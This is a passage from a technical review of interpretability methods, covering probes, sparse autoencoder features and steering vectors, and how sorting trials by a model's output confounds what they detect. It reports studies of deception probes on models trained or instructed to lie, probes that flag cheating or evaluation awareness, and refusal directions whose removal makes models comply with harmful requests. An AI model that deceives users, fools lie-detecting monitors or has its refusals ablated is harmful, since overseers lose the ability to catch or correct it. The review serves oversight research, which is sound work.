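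Jayabahu then trained probes on ally and rival trials together, labelled with the true bit. These had an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out rival trials in all three runs. A probe can no longer fit the labels by following the prescribed answer, because the true bit equals that answer for allies and its opposite for rivals. A linear probe can't fit them by combining the prescribed answer with the user's role either, because no weighted sum of the two reproduces that pattern.

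Four other reward-trained versions, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, gave similar results, with ally-trained probes scoring between 0.000 and 0.056 and mixed probes scoring 1.000. In two further models, the ally-trained probe did not invert, scoring 0.815 and 0.969. Those models gave every rival the same answer regardless of the bit. So the proof determines the sum of the two AUROCs, but not which one will be high.

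### What the answer code separates

In a simpler version of the game, the model replies with the digit itself. The prescribed answer is then also the output token, so a late probe could succeed by detecting preparation for a "0" or a "1". Jayabahu prevents this by redrawing the code's letters on every trial. "K" might mean 1 on one trial and 0 on the next, so knowing which letter is coming reveals almost nothing about the bit or the prescribed answer. The ally-trained probe scored 0.006 with this code, so preparation for a particular letter is unlikely to explain the result.

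The code separates an answer's meaning from its wording, but separating the truth from the prescribed answer requires rival trials. The code also doesn't reveal when a model always gives the same meaning. The two models that told rivals a fixed value still used both letters about equally, and they appeared to lie about half the time because the secret bit was 1 about half the time. Splitting the lying rate by the true bit reveals the fixed answer, since these models were truthful on every trial with one value of the bit and on none with the other.

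The choice of layer could have reversed the conclusion, since a researcher who examined only layer 16 would have seen a working truth probe. In the first Gemma run, the ally-trained probe worked well on rival trials through the early and middle layers, fell to 0.354 at layer 26 and stayed at 0.000 from layer 29 to the last layer, 42. The mixed probe reached 1.000 by layer 4 and stayed there. This fits the causal chain from evidence to output, in which the stated bit is the easiest feature to find that matches the ally labels early on, and features related to the answer are easier to find near the output.

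### How far the result goes

Mixed training used about twice as much data (700 trials against roughly 350) and included rival trials labelled with the truth. Jayabahu did not compare training sets of equal size, so separating the labels may not account for the whole gap between 0.006 and 1.000. Someone monitoring a model that nobody has yet caught lying may have no such labelled trials.

The bit also appears in the prompt, so the mixed probe may be reading a retained copy of it. To test this, Jayabahu made the model infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues under a rule that changed between trials. In a Gemma model instructed to lie, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, which is hard to explain by copying. But the models in these tests lied to rivals only some of the time, and three attempts to use reward to train a model to lie about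 an inferred bit failed. The most striking result, near-total inversion in a model trained to lie on every rival trial, therefore comes from a setup where the prompt stated the bit.

It is also unclear whether the ally-trained probe reads the answer the task prescribes or the answer the model is about to give. The Gemma model almost never made a mistake, so the two were the same on nearly every trial. Trials on which the model erred could distinguish them, but Jayabahu does not report that comparison. A state representing the prescribed answer could be an upstream cause of the model's answer, whereas a state representing the answer it is about to give would be a response feature.

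Decoding the bit perfectly doesn't show that the model uses it, either. When Jayabahu added the mixed probe's direction to the activations of the reward-trained Gemma model, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. In a version that lied when instructed to, varying how much of the mixed direction was added moved the share of truthful answers, on trials whose bit was 1, only between 37% and 52%. The ally-trained direction moved it between 16% and 93%. Choosing the probe with the larger effect on the output would therefore have meant choosing the ally-trained one, which is worse at reading the truth.

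### Refitted and frozen probes

Studies often compare probes across prompts, models or stages of training. The researcher can refit the probe in each condition or fit one probe and apply it unchanged in all of them, and the two methods can give very different results.

Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B fifteen versions of the instruction to deceive rivals, from a mild hint to a strict command, without changing the model's weights. A probe trained on one version was kept frozen and tested on the other fourteen. Probes refitted to each of those fourteen versions' ally trials had truth AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival trials, which made it look as though some wordings had caused the model to conceal the truth. The frozen probe's AUROCs stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one version, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same rival trials. Both had classified that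 version's held-out ally trials perfectly, so ordinary validation would not have revealed the refitted probe's failure.

The model's behaviour doesn't explain the spread in probe scores. Under two of the wordings, the model lied to rivals at nearly the same rate (80.3% and 80.5%), but the refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

Freezing a probe is not always safer than refitting it. When Jayabahu applied mixed probes from the stated-bit task to the inferred-bit task, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. A frozen probe tests whether one direction keeps its meaning across conditions, and a refitted probe tests whether some direction fits the labels in each condition. The refitted result is informative only if those labels identify the property of interest. Reporting both results takes little extra work, and a large gap between them is a reason to doubt any claim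 that the model's representation has changed.

### When the label is an instruction

Some deception probes don't use the model's answers as labels. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) adopts a method from earlier work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, in which the system prompt tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. The researcher then inserts the same factual statement as the model's reply in both cases and trains the probe to tell which instruction came before it. The probe does not see the last five tokens of the statement, so that it can't rely on whether the completed statement is true.

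This design sorts trials by cause, in this case an instruction, and keeps the words of the reply identical across groups. However, the instruction may or may not produce the state of interest. The probe could learn an intention to deceive, a tendency to play a role, or just a trace of the instruction's wording.

Where a model writes its own answers, Jayabahu shows how to calculate how often the instruction and the behaviour coincide. With equal numbers of trials under each instruction, and counting only trials where the deceptive one calls for a lie, the rate of agreement is

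½ × [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

where each d is the share of answers that are lies under that instruction. Llama-3.1-8B lied on 11.8% of such trials under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so the two labels agreed 78.5% of the time. For a perfectly obedient model they would always agree, and no test on similar trials could distinguish a lie detector from an instruction detector. In another test, Jayabahu inserted replies that gave no value for the bit, so none of them was a lie. Probes still told the instructions apart, with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.95 even on new episodes and wordings.

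Natarajan and colleagues measured how much the instructions matter. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B with different instruction pairs, factual statements, token selections and layers, and tested them on samples from three deception datasets. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, the layer 2.7%, the factual statements 2.5% and the token selection 0.6%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

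They conclude that the probes detect deceptive intent and not the content of statements. The variance figures are consistent with that, but they would look much the same if the probes responded to other features of the instructions, such as a request to play a part. Natarajan and colleagues found that their baseline probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. The small share of variance for layer also doesn't establish that layer matters little in general, because they tried only layers 20, 25 and 31. In Jayabahu's game, on the same base model, the largest change was between the middle layers and the end.

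In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested the role-play explanation using two probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained on Llama-3.3-70B, one on instruction pairs and one on role-play scenarios. They applied both probes to replies that misled nobody. In a recital task, for example, the model is an actor rehearsing a student's false excuse for late homework. On recital, sarcasm, counterfactual statements and a game called "wrong answers only", both probes labelled between 87% and 100% of the honest replies as deceptive.

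The probes did better on other tasks, with false positive rates below 36% when the model paraphrased or translated a deceptive line or spoke as a visiting alien. When it spoke as a medieval peasant, the role-play probe wrongly flagged 96% of replies and the instruction-pair probe 4%, so no single surface feature explains all the errors. The easier tasks also differ in ways that could help the probes. In a published example, the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country. The sample translation ends with a neutral comment on the translation, which lowers a score averaged over the whole reply.

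Gupta and colleagues limit their conclusion to these two probes under these conditions. The instruction-pair probe was also trained on truncated statements, whereas the stress tests used complete replies. Even so, a monitor that flags nearly every rehearsed line can't be called a detector of intent to deceive.

### Probes trained on right and wrong answers

Correctness probes are a clear case of sorting by output, because their labels come from the model's performance. Cencerrado and colleagues recorded the activations of six open-weight models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, at the last token of a trivia question. They then let the model answer and labelled each question by whether the answer was right. Because they recorded the activations before the answer, the probe couldn't have used the answer's words.

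The trivia-trained direction also predicted success on questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals. On birth years, its AUROC was 0.10 to 0.22 higher than that of the best alternative. The alternatives included classifiers that saw only the text of the question, so the activations contained useful information beyond the topic. However, the direction failed on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Some models answered "I don't know" without being prompted to, mostly on questions with low probe scores, which suggests that the direction also reflects confidence.

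The probe might therefore be reading knowledge, confidence or the difficulty of the question. Difficulty is the easiest to test. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, divides all the pairs of one right and one wrong attempt into pairs from the same question and pairs from different questions:

AUROC_pooled = λ × AUROC_within + (1 − λ) × AUROC_between

where λ is the share of pairs from the same question. A score that depends only on the question ties on every same-question pair, so its within-question AUROC is exactly 0.5. With one attempt per question, as in Cencerrado and colleagues' experiment, λ is zero and the AUROC measures only how well the probe ranks questions.

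Sampling several answers per question helps little if the researcher still pools all the pairs of right and wrong answers. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, a 2026 study of how sure models are of each token, found that about 99% of these pairs came from different questions. One certainty measure had an AUROC of 0.801 on those pairs and 0.583 on same-question pairs. Its AUROC over all pairs was 0.799, which hid the weaker same-question result.

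Bulut reconstructed a probe that predicts success after a reasoning model has written only four tokens, using 256 attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems. Its pooled AUROC was 0.849, but within the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures, it was 0.496, about chance. Scoring each attempt by how often the model's other attempts at that problem succeeded, without using activations, gave 0.981 on the pooled trials. The probe had mostly learned to recognise hard problems. A probe designed to find information about individual attempts found some, but its AUROC was only 0.556 after 32 tokens.

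A question that is hard for one model may be easy for another. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used one model's activations on a question to predict whether a different model would answer it correctly. This worked about as well as using the second model's own activations. On questions that only one of the two models got right, a model's own activations were about 5% better for factual questions and no better for mathematics. Choosing questions this way is filtering by output, and it puts the other model's activations at a disadvantage, because any sign in them that the other model succeeded now leads to a wrong prediction. The 5% may therefore be too high, but the difference between factual questions and mathematics matches the failure on GSM8K.

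Confidence can confound a correctness probe even when question difficulty is held constant. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) paired one right and one wrong answer to each question and used the average difference between their activations as a correctness direction. Lu then asked the model, in a separate turn, whether it believed each answer was correct. In all eight transfers between mathematics and film questions, across four models, the direction tended to score wrong answers the model endorsed higher than right answers it rejected, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874.

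In these conflicting cases, correctness is the reverse of self-judgement, so the proof from the ally and rival game applies again, and an AUROC of 0.874 for self-judgement is 0.126 for correctness. Lu's cases are not typical, because they include only confident judgements on questions that the model sometimes gets right. A probe that uses confidence to predict correctness will fail on them even if it works well on ordinary answers. Still, the results show that these directions reflected confidence more than correctness.

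A probe can also pick up on the form of an answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compares right and wrong answers to the same question partway through the text, and finds that the wrong answer usually states its conclusion first. The probe scored the right answer higher in 76% of the pairs where this happened, but in only 52% of the remaining pairs, which is close to chance.

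Neither difficulty nor self-judgement fully explains probe performance. In *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a correctness probe outperformed the model's own yes-or-no verdict at all five difficulty levels of a mathematics dataset in each of three models, by 0.021 to 0.188 AUROC. Difficulty still varies within each of these coarse levels, but the probe evidently captured information missing from the verdict. The evidence best supports reading a question-only probe as an estimate of how likely the model is to answer a given question correctly. For facts, this estimate is partly specific to the model; for mathematics, it mostly reflects difficulty. Such a probe is useful for deciding when to trust a model, but it is weak evidence that the model represents whether a particular answer is true.

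### What to check in a paper

A reader can start by counting how often the label agrees with its most plausible rival on the training trials: the prescribed answer for a truth probe, the instruction for a lie detector, or the model's own verdict for a correctness probe. If the two agree on a share p of trials, and a test needs at least n disagreements, Jayabahu gives the minimum number of trials as

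N ≥ n / (1 − p)

Collecting 25 disagreements takes 500 trials at 95% agreement and 2,500 at 99%. If agreement is complete, no number of trials is enough. A paper that doesn't report its number of disagreements hasn't justified the name it gives its probe. Splitting the probe's direction into SAE features can suggest what the probe responds to, but it can't replace trials with disagreements.

High accuracy on held-out trials of the same kind is weak evidence that a probe detects the intended property. When Natarajan and colleagues trained and tested probes on the same deception dataset, they obtained AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets, whatever the probes were detecting. Tests on examples that resemble the target but lack the property are more informative. These could be non-deceptive fiction and sarcasm for a deception probe, or ordinary questions formatted like exam items for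 a probe of evaluation awareness (whether a model registers that it is being tested).

If a probe's AUROC is well below 0.5, readers should check for a reversed label before considering hidden knowledge. For correctness probes, they should look for the number of attempts per question and the score of a baseline given only the question. Results from one layer, particularly the last, should appear alongside results from every layer. Studies that compare model families should choose token positions carefully, because chat formats place different text before the reply. For example, the third-to-last prompt token falls inside a longer header in Llama than in Gemma, so a difference between the two models at that position may come from the formatting.

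## Choosing sparse autoencoder features

An SAE has far more features than researchers can test. The dictionaries in many of the studies below hold 16,384 features for a single layer, and *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) typically uses one with two million. Testing a feature properly means changing it, running the model many times and grading the results. Most studies therefore give every feature a score that takes little compute and intervene only on the features that score highest, so a relevant feature that scores low is never tested.

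In the table of common scores below, fᵢ is the activation of feature i, dᵢ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction, w is a probe's weight vector, and M is a measure of the output, such as the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False".

| Rule | Score | Features that score highly | Left out of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation difference | average fᵢ in one group minus average fᵢ in the other | those much more active in one group | any effect on the output |
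| Probe alignment | \|w · dᵢ\| | those that point along the probe | whether the feature is ever active |
| Gradient | average of \|∂M/∂fᵢ\| | those that would move the output if they changed slightly | whether the feature is ever active |
| Attribution | ∂M/∂fᵢ × (fᵢ − baseline) | active features that currently move the output | effects that aren't roughly linear |

### Differences in activity

The first rule has many variants. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, compare four: average activation, how often a feature is active, the two combined, and mutual information with the model's behaviour. All four favour features whose activity differs between the groups, so they depend on how the researcher formed the groups. Grouping by the model's answers gives late features the advantage derived earlier. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant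 features suppress emergent misalignment* ranks features by how much they changed when the company fine-tuned a model on bad advice, which is sorting by cause.

Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025) explicitly sort trials by the model's output in *CorrSteer*. For each of about 400,000 features in Gemma-2-2B, they correlate the feature's activation with whether the model answered correctly. They read the activations from the tokens the model generates, to find features close to the output. That makes sense for steering, but it also includes features whose activation merely results from text the model has already written.

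On multiple-choice tests, the method mostly found features for structured output. Adding the best-correlated feature from each layer raised accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 52.2% to 55.5%. In a run that did not constrain the form of the reply, features chosen on MMLU raised accuracy on the harder MMLU-Pro from 14.0% to 19.7%, while features chosen on MMLU-Pro itself raised it only to 17.6%. Cho and colleagues attribute this transfer to the shared format. Steering made almost no difference on short factual questions. The gains therefore probably come more from the form of the answers than from better knowledge.

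One version of the method then tests each feature and keeps only those that improve accuracy. In Llama-3.1-8B, 24 of 31 candidates passed this test on MMLU, but only 5 of 31 did on MMLU-Pro. A high correlation with correct answers therefore predicted a feature's effect fairly well on MMLU but poorly on MMLU-Pro.

The order within a shortlist is also unreliable. Liu and colleagues kept the top 50 features and added another 50 drawn at random from the next hundred. Some of the 32 sets they made this way steered Gemma-2-2B better than the top 100 did. A few would have done so by luck, but another reason is that SAEs often split one concept into several similar features, which can receive very different scores. Adding features that pointed in nearly the same direction as the top ones improved steering in all 24 comparisons, though usually by less than two percentage points.

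### Gradients and attribution

A gradient picks out features that could change the output, including features that were never active on the prompts in question. Attribution is the gradient score described earlier, with the feature's return to a baseline as the proposed change. Dupre la Tour and Mossing write the score at one token as

δ = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

where a is the activation vector, ā is its average over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the loss on a given completion. The loss is lower when the completion is more probable, hence the minus sign. The estimate is poor when the gradient changes a lot between a and ā.

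They applied it to a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and had begun to misbehave on other subjects. They used 35 pairs of completions, each with one misaligned and one acceptable reply to the same prompt. For each reply, they averaged δ over the prompt's tokens, then subtracted one reply's score from the other's. Because both replies share a prompt, an ordinary activation difference over it would be zero, as in the repeated bread trials. The gradients still differ because they depend on the reply, so the score can identify active features that favour one reply over the other.

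The top 100 features by this attribution score included more that could steer a model towards or away from misalignment than the top 100 by activation difference did. But the activation differences came from comparing the misaligned model with a separate aligned one, so the two shortlists differ in the groups compared as well as in the score used. Steering also tests roughly what attribution estimates, so the test favours attribution.

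The same feature ranked first in a second experiment, on a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%. The feature is most active on heated political argument, and steering with it produces aggressive, extreme prose. It may affect the tone of a bad reply more than whether the model gives one, although the experiments don't test this.

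An attribution score also depends on which output it measures. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) multiplies the sensitivity of a probe's prediction by average activation. A high score therefore identifies what the probe uses, which may have little influence on the language model.

### Probe alignment against gradients

*Decodability is Not Causality* compares the two rules that don't use feature activity. The researchers instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively and had it reply "True" or "False" to factual statements. They used a probe direction that separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. At the last token of the prompt, they ranked the 16,384 SAE features at layer 20, once by alignment with the probe and once by the gradient of the margin between "True" and "False".

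| Features taken from each ranking | Found in both | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 7 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 12 | 0.61 |
| 200 | 22 | 2.44 |

The overlap of about 12% is far above chance but still small, and the two full rankings have a correlation of only 0.10.

The researchers then ablated sets of features by subtracting each feature's contribution fᵢdᵢ from the residual stream, and counted how many answers flipped. Removing shared features, which ranked near the top for both alignment and gradient, flipped 13% of answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing probe-only features, which ranked high for alignment but not for gradient, flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model still replied "True" or "False" every time. The probe's score shifted more when they removed probe-only features (24%) than when they removed shared ones (5%).

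The contrast between 27% and 6% is the most favourable one. Across five resamples of the data, removing sets of 23 features flipped 10.5% of answers for shared features and 5.9% for probe-only features. Ranking features on half of the statements and testing on the other half gave 12.2% and 8.5%. Shared features still flipped more answers, but the gap was much narrower. Removing more shared features did not always flip more answers. The rate peaked at 31% with 96 features and fell to 10% with 126, because the lowest-ranked features had the opposite effect.

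A comparison of sets of 16 features helps to explain why the shared ones did better:

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Activation-aware set | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| Shared | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Top by probe alignment | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Top by gradient | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Ranking features by gradient alone did no better than ranking them by probe alignment. The activation-aware set came from a search for a few features that reproduce the probe's score, taking into account how active each one is. Removing this set flipped nearly as many answers as removing the entire probe direction (18.1%). So the probe had found a direction that affects the output, and the mistake was to rank features by alignment without checking whether they were active. The paper limits its conclusion in the same way.

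Two side results are useful for planning such a study. First, logistic-regression probes trained with different penalties on large weights all classified the training statements with at least 98% accuracy, yet relied on different features. The unpenalised and most heavily penalised probes had an overlap of only 0.07 in their top 30 features (shared features divided by all features in either list). The features a probe relies on can therefore depend on an arbitrary setting. Second, for a probe that detects cheating on programming tasks in Qwen3-8B, the SAE's reconstruction preserved only 26% of the probe's margin, so ablating SAE features barely changed the probe's predictions on the real activations. Researchers should check that the SAE has kept the signal before interpreting its features.

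### Truth or the word "True"

On 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%. *Decodability is Not Causality* takes the consistent direction of the flips as a sign of causation, and interprets the result as controlling the output without restoring honesty. On this account, the shared features signal that the statement is true, so removing them removes evidence for answering "True".

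The direction of the flips is less informative than it looks, because the model had first answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements. If every answer had been equally likely to flip, about 80 of the 90 flips would have been from "True" to "False". The actual number was higher, at 86, but the starting answers account for most of the imbalance.

These features may instead make the model more likely to output "True" regardless of the statement, which would make them response features. This is an inference, although one of the paper's captions comes close to it with the phrase "fixed output bias". It is plausible because the gradient score used to select them is high for any feature that changes how likely "True" is relative to "False".

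The accuracy figures narrow down the possible explanations a little. Each flip changes whether an answer is correct, so 90 flips with a net loss of 58 correct answers means that 74 went from right to wrong and 16 from wrong to right. At least 70 of the 86 new "False" answers were therefore about true statements. Features that carry evidence of truth would produce that pattern, but so could a uniform push towards "True" if the deceptive instruction had already brought the model close to answering "False" on true statements. In a separate breakdown by topic, negated translations had five flips towards "True" and four towards "False". A simple push towards "True" doesn't explain those five, but they are too few to be conclusive.

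Measuring how far the margin moves, separately for true and false statements, would be more informative than counting flipped answers. A fixed push towards the word "True" should move both by about the same amount, whereas evidence of truth should have a larger effect on true statements. The researchers could also use Jayabahu's answer code, in which the letters that stand for the two answers change from trial to trial. Removing evidence of truth would still shift answers towards whichever letter meant "false", while removing a push towards the word "True" should have little effect. That test would not separate evidence of truth from a general tendency to affirm, so the question in some trials should be whether the statement is false, because the two would then favour opposite answers.

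### Input features and output features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure separately what a feature responds to and what it does to the output. They start by applying the logit lens to the feature's direction, which gives the 20 tokens that it would most directly promote. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that appear in that list. For the output score, they amplify the feature while the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," and compute

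P = (1 − r/|V|) × p

S_out = P(amplified) − P(normal)

where r is the rank of the best-placed token from the list, p is its probability, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary.

Few features score high on both measures. In Gemma-2-2B and 9B, features in the first half of the network tend to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while features in the last third tend to show the reverse. For example, one feature at layer 8 of the smaller model is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82. Amplifying it moderately has no useful effect, and amplifying it strongly makes the model repeat "school". A feature at layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it makes the model write fluent sentences about hair.

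Features in the middle layers score low on both. They could well include an upstream cause that works through other features, such as the evidence of a disturbance in the bread experiment. The output score measures whether a feature promotes its own tokens, so a researcher who used it to look for causes of a decision would tend to keep response features and discard the rest.

The filter does help with steering. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, discarding features with output scores below 0.1 raised Arad and colleagues' SAE scores from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another, or by factors of about 1.9 and 1.2. The published SAE scores for those layers were lower, at 0.191 and 0.140, so using them as the baseline would overstate the filter's effect.

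They conclude that a feature's activations are a poor guide to how well it will steer. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) qualify this. They matched features to the topic tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, then filtered the features by output score. Those that remained steered almost as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning. Even without the filter, features matched to a tag often pushed the model towards that topic. Activations can therefore be a useful guide when the labels are good and the concept is concrete, like baseball.

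### Features that follow wording

Reasoning is a much less concrete concept, and several studies have looked for it by comparing SAE features on step-by-step solutions and on other text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested what this method finds in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*. The method sorts by the type of text given to the model rather than by the model's output, but both kinds of sorting produce groups that differ in more than the property of interest. For example, written reasoning is full of words such as "wait" and "let's".

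For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, Ma and colleagues took the 100 features that best separated reasoning text from ordinary web text. They then added to the ordinary text a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each feature. Across the combinations, 45% to 90% of the features became more active. These figures include small effects and use the strongest result from several ways of inserting tokens. In the three main models, 23 to 66 of the 100 features showed large effects.

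For 248 features that had not responded, a language model wrote two kinds of counterexample: texts without reasoning that drove the feature above 50% of its usual maximum, and paraphrases of real reasoning that brought it below 5%. None of the 248 passed as a genuine reasoning feature. However, the language model had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind, so a feature that usually tracks reasoning could still fail.

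Ma and colleagues suggest that sparsity itself favours such cues. Suppose a reasoning text produces a fixed cue of strength 1 in one direction, plus variation of total size 1 spread over 100 other directions, so that a typical coordinate of the variation is about 0.1. A sparse code with penalty λ = 0.5 sets to zero any coordinate smaller than λ/2, or 0.25. Only about 1% of the variation's coordinates survive, while the cue keeps three-quarters of its size. This simplified model ignores how SAEs learn their dictionaries, but it gives a reason to expect a feature for "wait" more often than a feature for changing one's mind.

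Some features do better. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, trained SAEs on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. For each of five kinds of reasoning, they chose one feature, fixed its threshold, and tested it on passages rewritten to remove only the telltale words (cue-free) or only the reasoning (cue-only). The feature for backtracking (abandoning a failed plan) detected 66% of the cue-free passages, while the equivalent features from two token-level SAEs detected under 5%. However, one of those token-level SAEs had the best detection rate on the original passages, so an ordinary held-out test would have favoured it.

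The 66% is the most striking figure in the study, but the averages over the five kinds of reasoning also favored passage-level SAEs. The mean of cue-free detection and cue-only rejection was 59% to 64% for three versions of a related passage-level SAE, against 47% and 26% for the two token-level SAEs. A feature that never became active would score 50%. The test was also harder on the token-level SAEs, because Wang and colleagues built it around the words that most activated them. Still, the result shows that a feature can respond to a pattern of reasoning when the wording changes. The study tested this on text that the model reads, and didn't test whether the model uses the same feature when it reasons.

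### Starting from behaviour

Using outputs can go wrong in many ways, but Goyal, Daumé and colleagues argue for starting from them in *Causal Differentiating Concepts*. Labelled contrasts can find only concepts that somebody thought to label. SAEs avoid that limit, but they don't show which features matter for a given behaviour, and they may split the relevant concept into pieces. The behaviour itself can show what is relevant and how finely to divide it.

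In their example, a model reads short biographies and judges whether each person earns a six-figure salary. It usually says yes for lawyers and no for painters, while for accountants the answer depends on gender. The biographies therefore fall into four classes by their probability of "yes", and the differences between the classes reveal two concepts, occupation and gender. A concept differentiates two classes if changing it can move an example from one class to the other and changing any other single concept cannot.

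The method trains a small encoder on the model's final layer. The encoder's few outputs must predict the class through a linear score for each class, and each pair of classes must have examples that differ in only one output. Goyal and colleagues prove that if the real concepts meet both conditions, the encoder recovers them, up to their order and scale. On Llama-3.1-8B, the encoder scored 0.86 for disentanglement, which measures how far each output captures a single concept. The two SAE features that best predicted the behaviour scored 0.49 at the best layer and 0.08 on average, so choosing SAE features by how well they predict an output worked badly here.

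The comparison leaves out the main difficulty with sorting by output, because Goyal and colleagues simulated the salary judgements from the gender and occupation labels. The model never produced these judgements, so it had no response features for them. They also studied real refusals, where the encoder's two outputs appeared to represent harmfulness and topic, but with no known causes to check these against. A readiness to write "I'm sorry" would also meet their definition if changing it alone could turn a refusal into an answer.

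The method also needs several classes of behaviour. Under its assumptions, each pair of classes differs in one concept, so a yes-or-no split can reveal only one concept. In the earlier coin example, where either evidence or readiness was enough for a yes, changing either one can turn some yes trials into noes, so the assumption fails.

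## Building and interpreting steering vectors

Researchers usually build a steering vector from the same kind of comparison as a probe, but use it to change activations instead of reading them. In concept injection the vector is only a stimulus, but in the studies below it is the proposed mechanism, so it matters what the vector represents.

The usual recipe is the difference in means mentioned earlier. For two groups of prompts, G₁ and G₀, and the activation h at layer l and token position i, it is

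r(l, i) = mean of h(l, i) over G₁ − mean of h(l, i) over G₀

A model with 32 layers and five usable token positions yields 160 such vectors, so the researcher also needs a score for choosing one.

The formula determines what r contains. Suppose, as an idealisation, that an activation is a sum of features, h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, where each v is a feature's direction and each a is its strength. Then

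r = Δa₁v₁ + Δa₂v₂ + …

where Δa is the difference in a feature's average strength between the groups. So r includes every feature that differs on average, whether or not the researcher had it in mind. If G₁ contains requests for help with fraud and G₀ contains requests for recipes, r will contain something about crime, something about food and, at any token where the model has begun preparing its reply, a readiness to refuse. The layer and token position determine which of these features the model has computed by then, and the selection score determines which mixture the researcher keeps. The model's output can influence any of these choices.

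### What successful steering shows

If adding r makes a model refuse, r contains something that can produce refusals, but it may not represent the reason for them. In the earlier chain from cause Z through mechanism M to response R, adding the same amount to any of the three raises R equally, so the response alone can't show which one was increased. The same ambiguity affects vectors for other states, such as awareness of an evaluation.

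A second task can help show whether a steering vector raises M or R, because raising R leaves M unchanged, whereas raising M also changes anything else that depends on it. The researcher therefore needs a task in which M and R make different answers more likely. Research on refusal provides the clearest example, though the first major study didn't include such a task.

### The single refusal direction

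In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They computed the direction r from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Adding r made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them comply with harmful ones.

The researchers chose what differs between the groups, so this is sorting by cause. The model's output still affected the analysis through the choice of token position. Arditi and colleagues took activations only from the post-instruction tokens, the fixed markers that a chat format places between the user's request and the model's reply, to see how the model formulates its response. This position suits that aim, but it also favours response features.

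The output came in again when they chose one vector from all the layers and positions. They scored the candidates with

refusal metric = log(P / (1 − P))

where P is the total probability of the tokens with which the model usually begins a refusal. The chosen vector had to raise this metric when added and lower it when removed. They rejected candidates that greatly altered predictions on harmless prompts, and all candidates from the last fifth of the layers. For the Gemma models, the only refusal token was "I". A vector that merely controlled whether the reply began with "I" could do well on this score, though probably not on the later tests, which used whole replies.

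They also used the metric to filter the validation and test prompts, dropping harmful instructions that the model seemed likely to answer and harmless ones that it seemed likely to refuse. This removed the prompts on which harm and refusal differ. The remaining prompts can't be used to tell which of the two r represents, because harm perfectly predicts refusal on them, just as the true bit perfectly predicts the prescribed answer on Jayabahu's ally trials.

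In one published example, Gemma 7B with r added declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Adding r may have made the model treat yoga as dangerous, or it may have made the model begin a refusal and then write a reason to fit the words it had already produced.

Changing the score doesn't remove this ambiguity. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *COSMIC*, object to scoring by refusal tokens, since "I" also begins "I can do that!" and some refusals open with other words. They choose the vector from activations alone. Let a be the average activation on harmless prompts and b the average on harmful ones, with a₊ the harmless average after adding the vector and b₋ the harmful average after removing it. The score is

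cos(a₊, b) + cos(a, b₋)

where the cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. A high score means that the vector makes each kind of prompt look, inside the model, like the other kind. Vectors chosen this way steered about as well as those from the earlier method. But harm and refusal still tend to coincide in the two groups. Siu and colleagues also compute the score in the tenth of layers where the groups differ most, which they expect to lie downstream of the point where the model forms the refusal. Leaving the output out of the score therefore doesn't make the chosen vector an upstream cause.

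### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish harmfulness from refusal in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the chat format's markers after the instruction. The model has read the entire request by either position.

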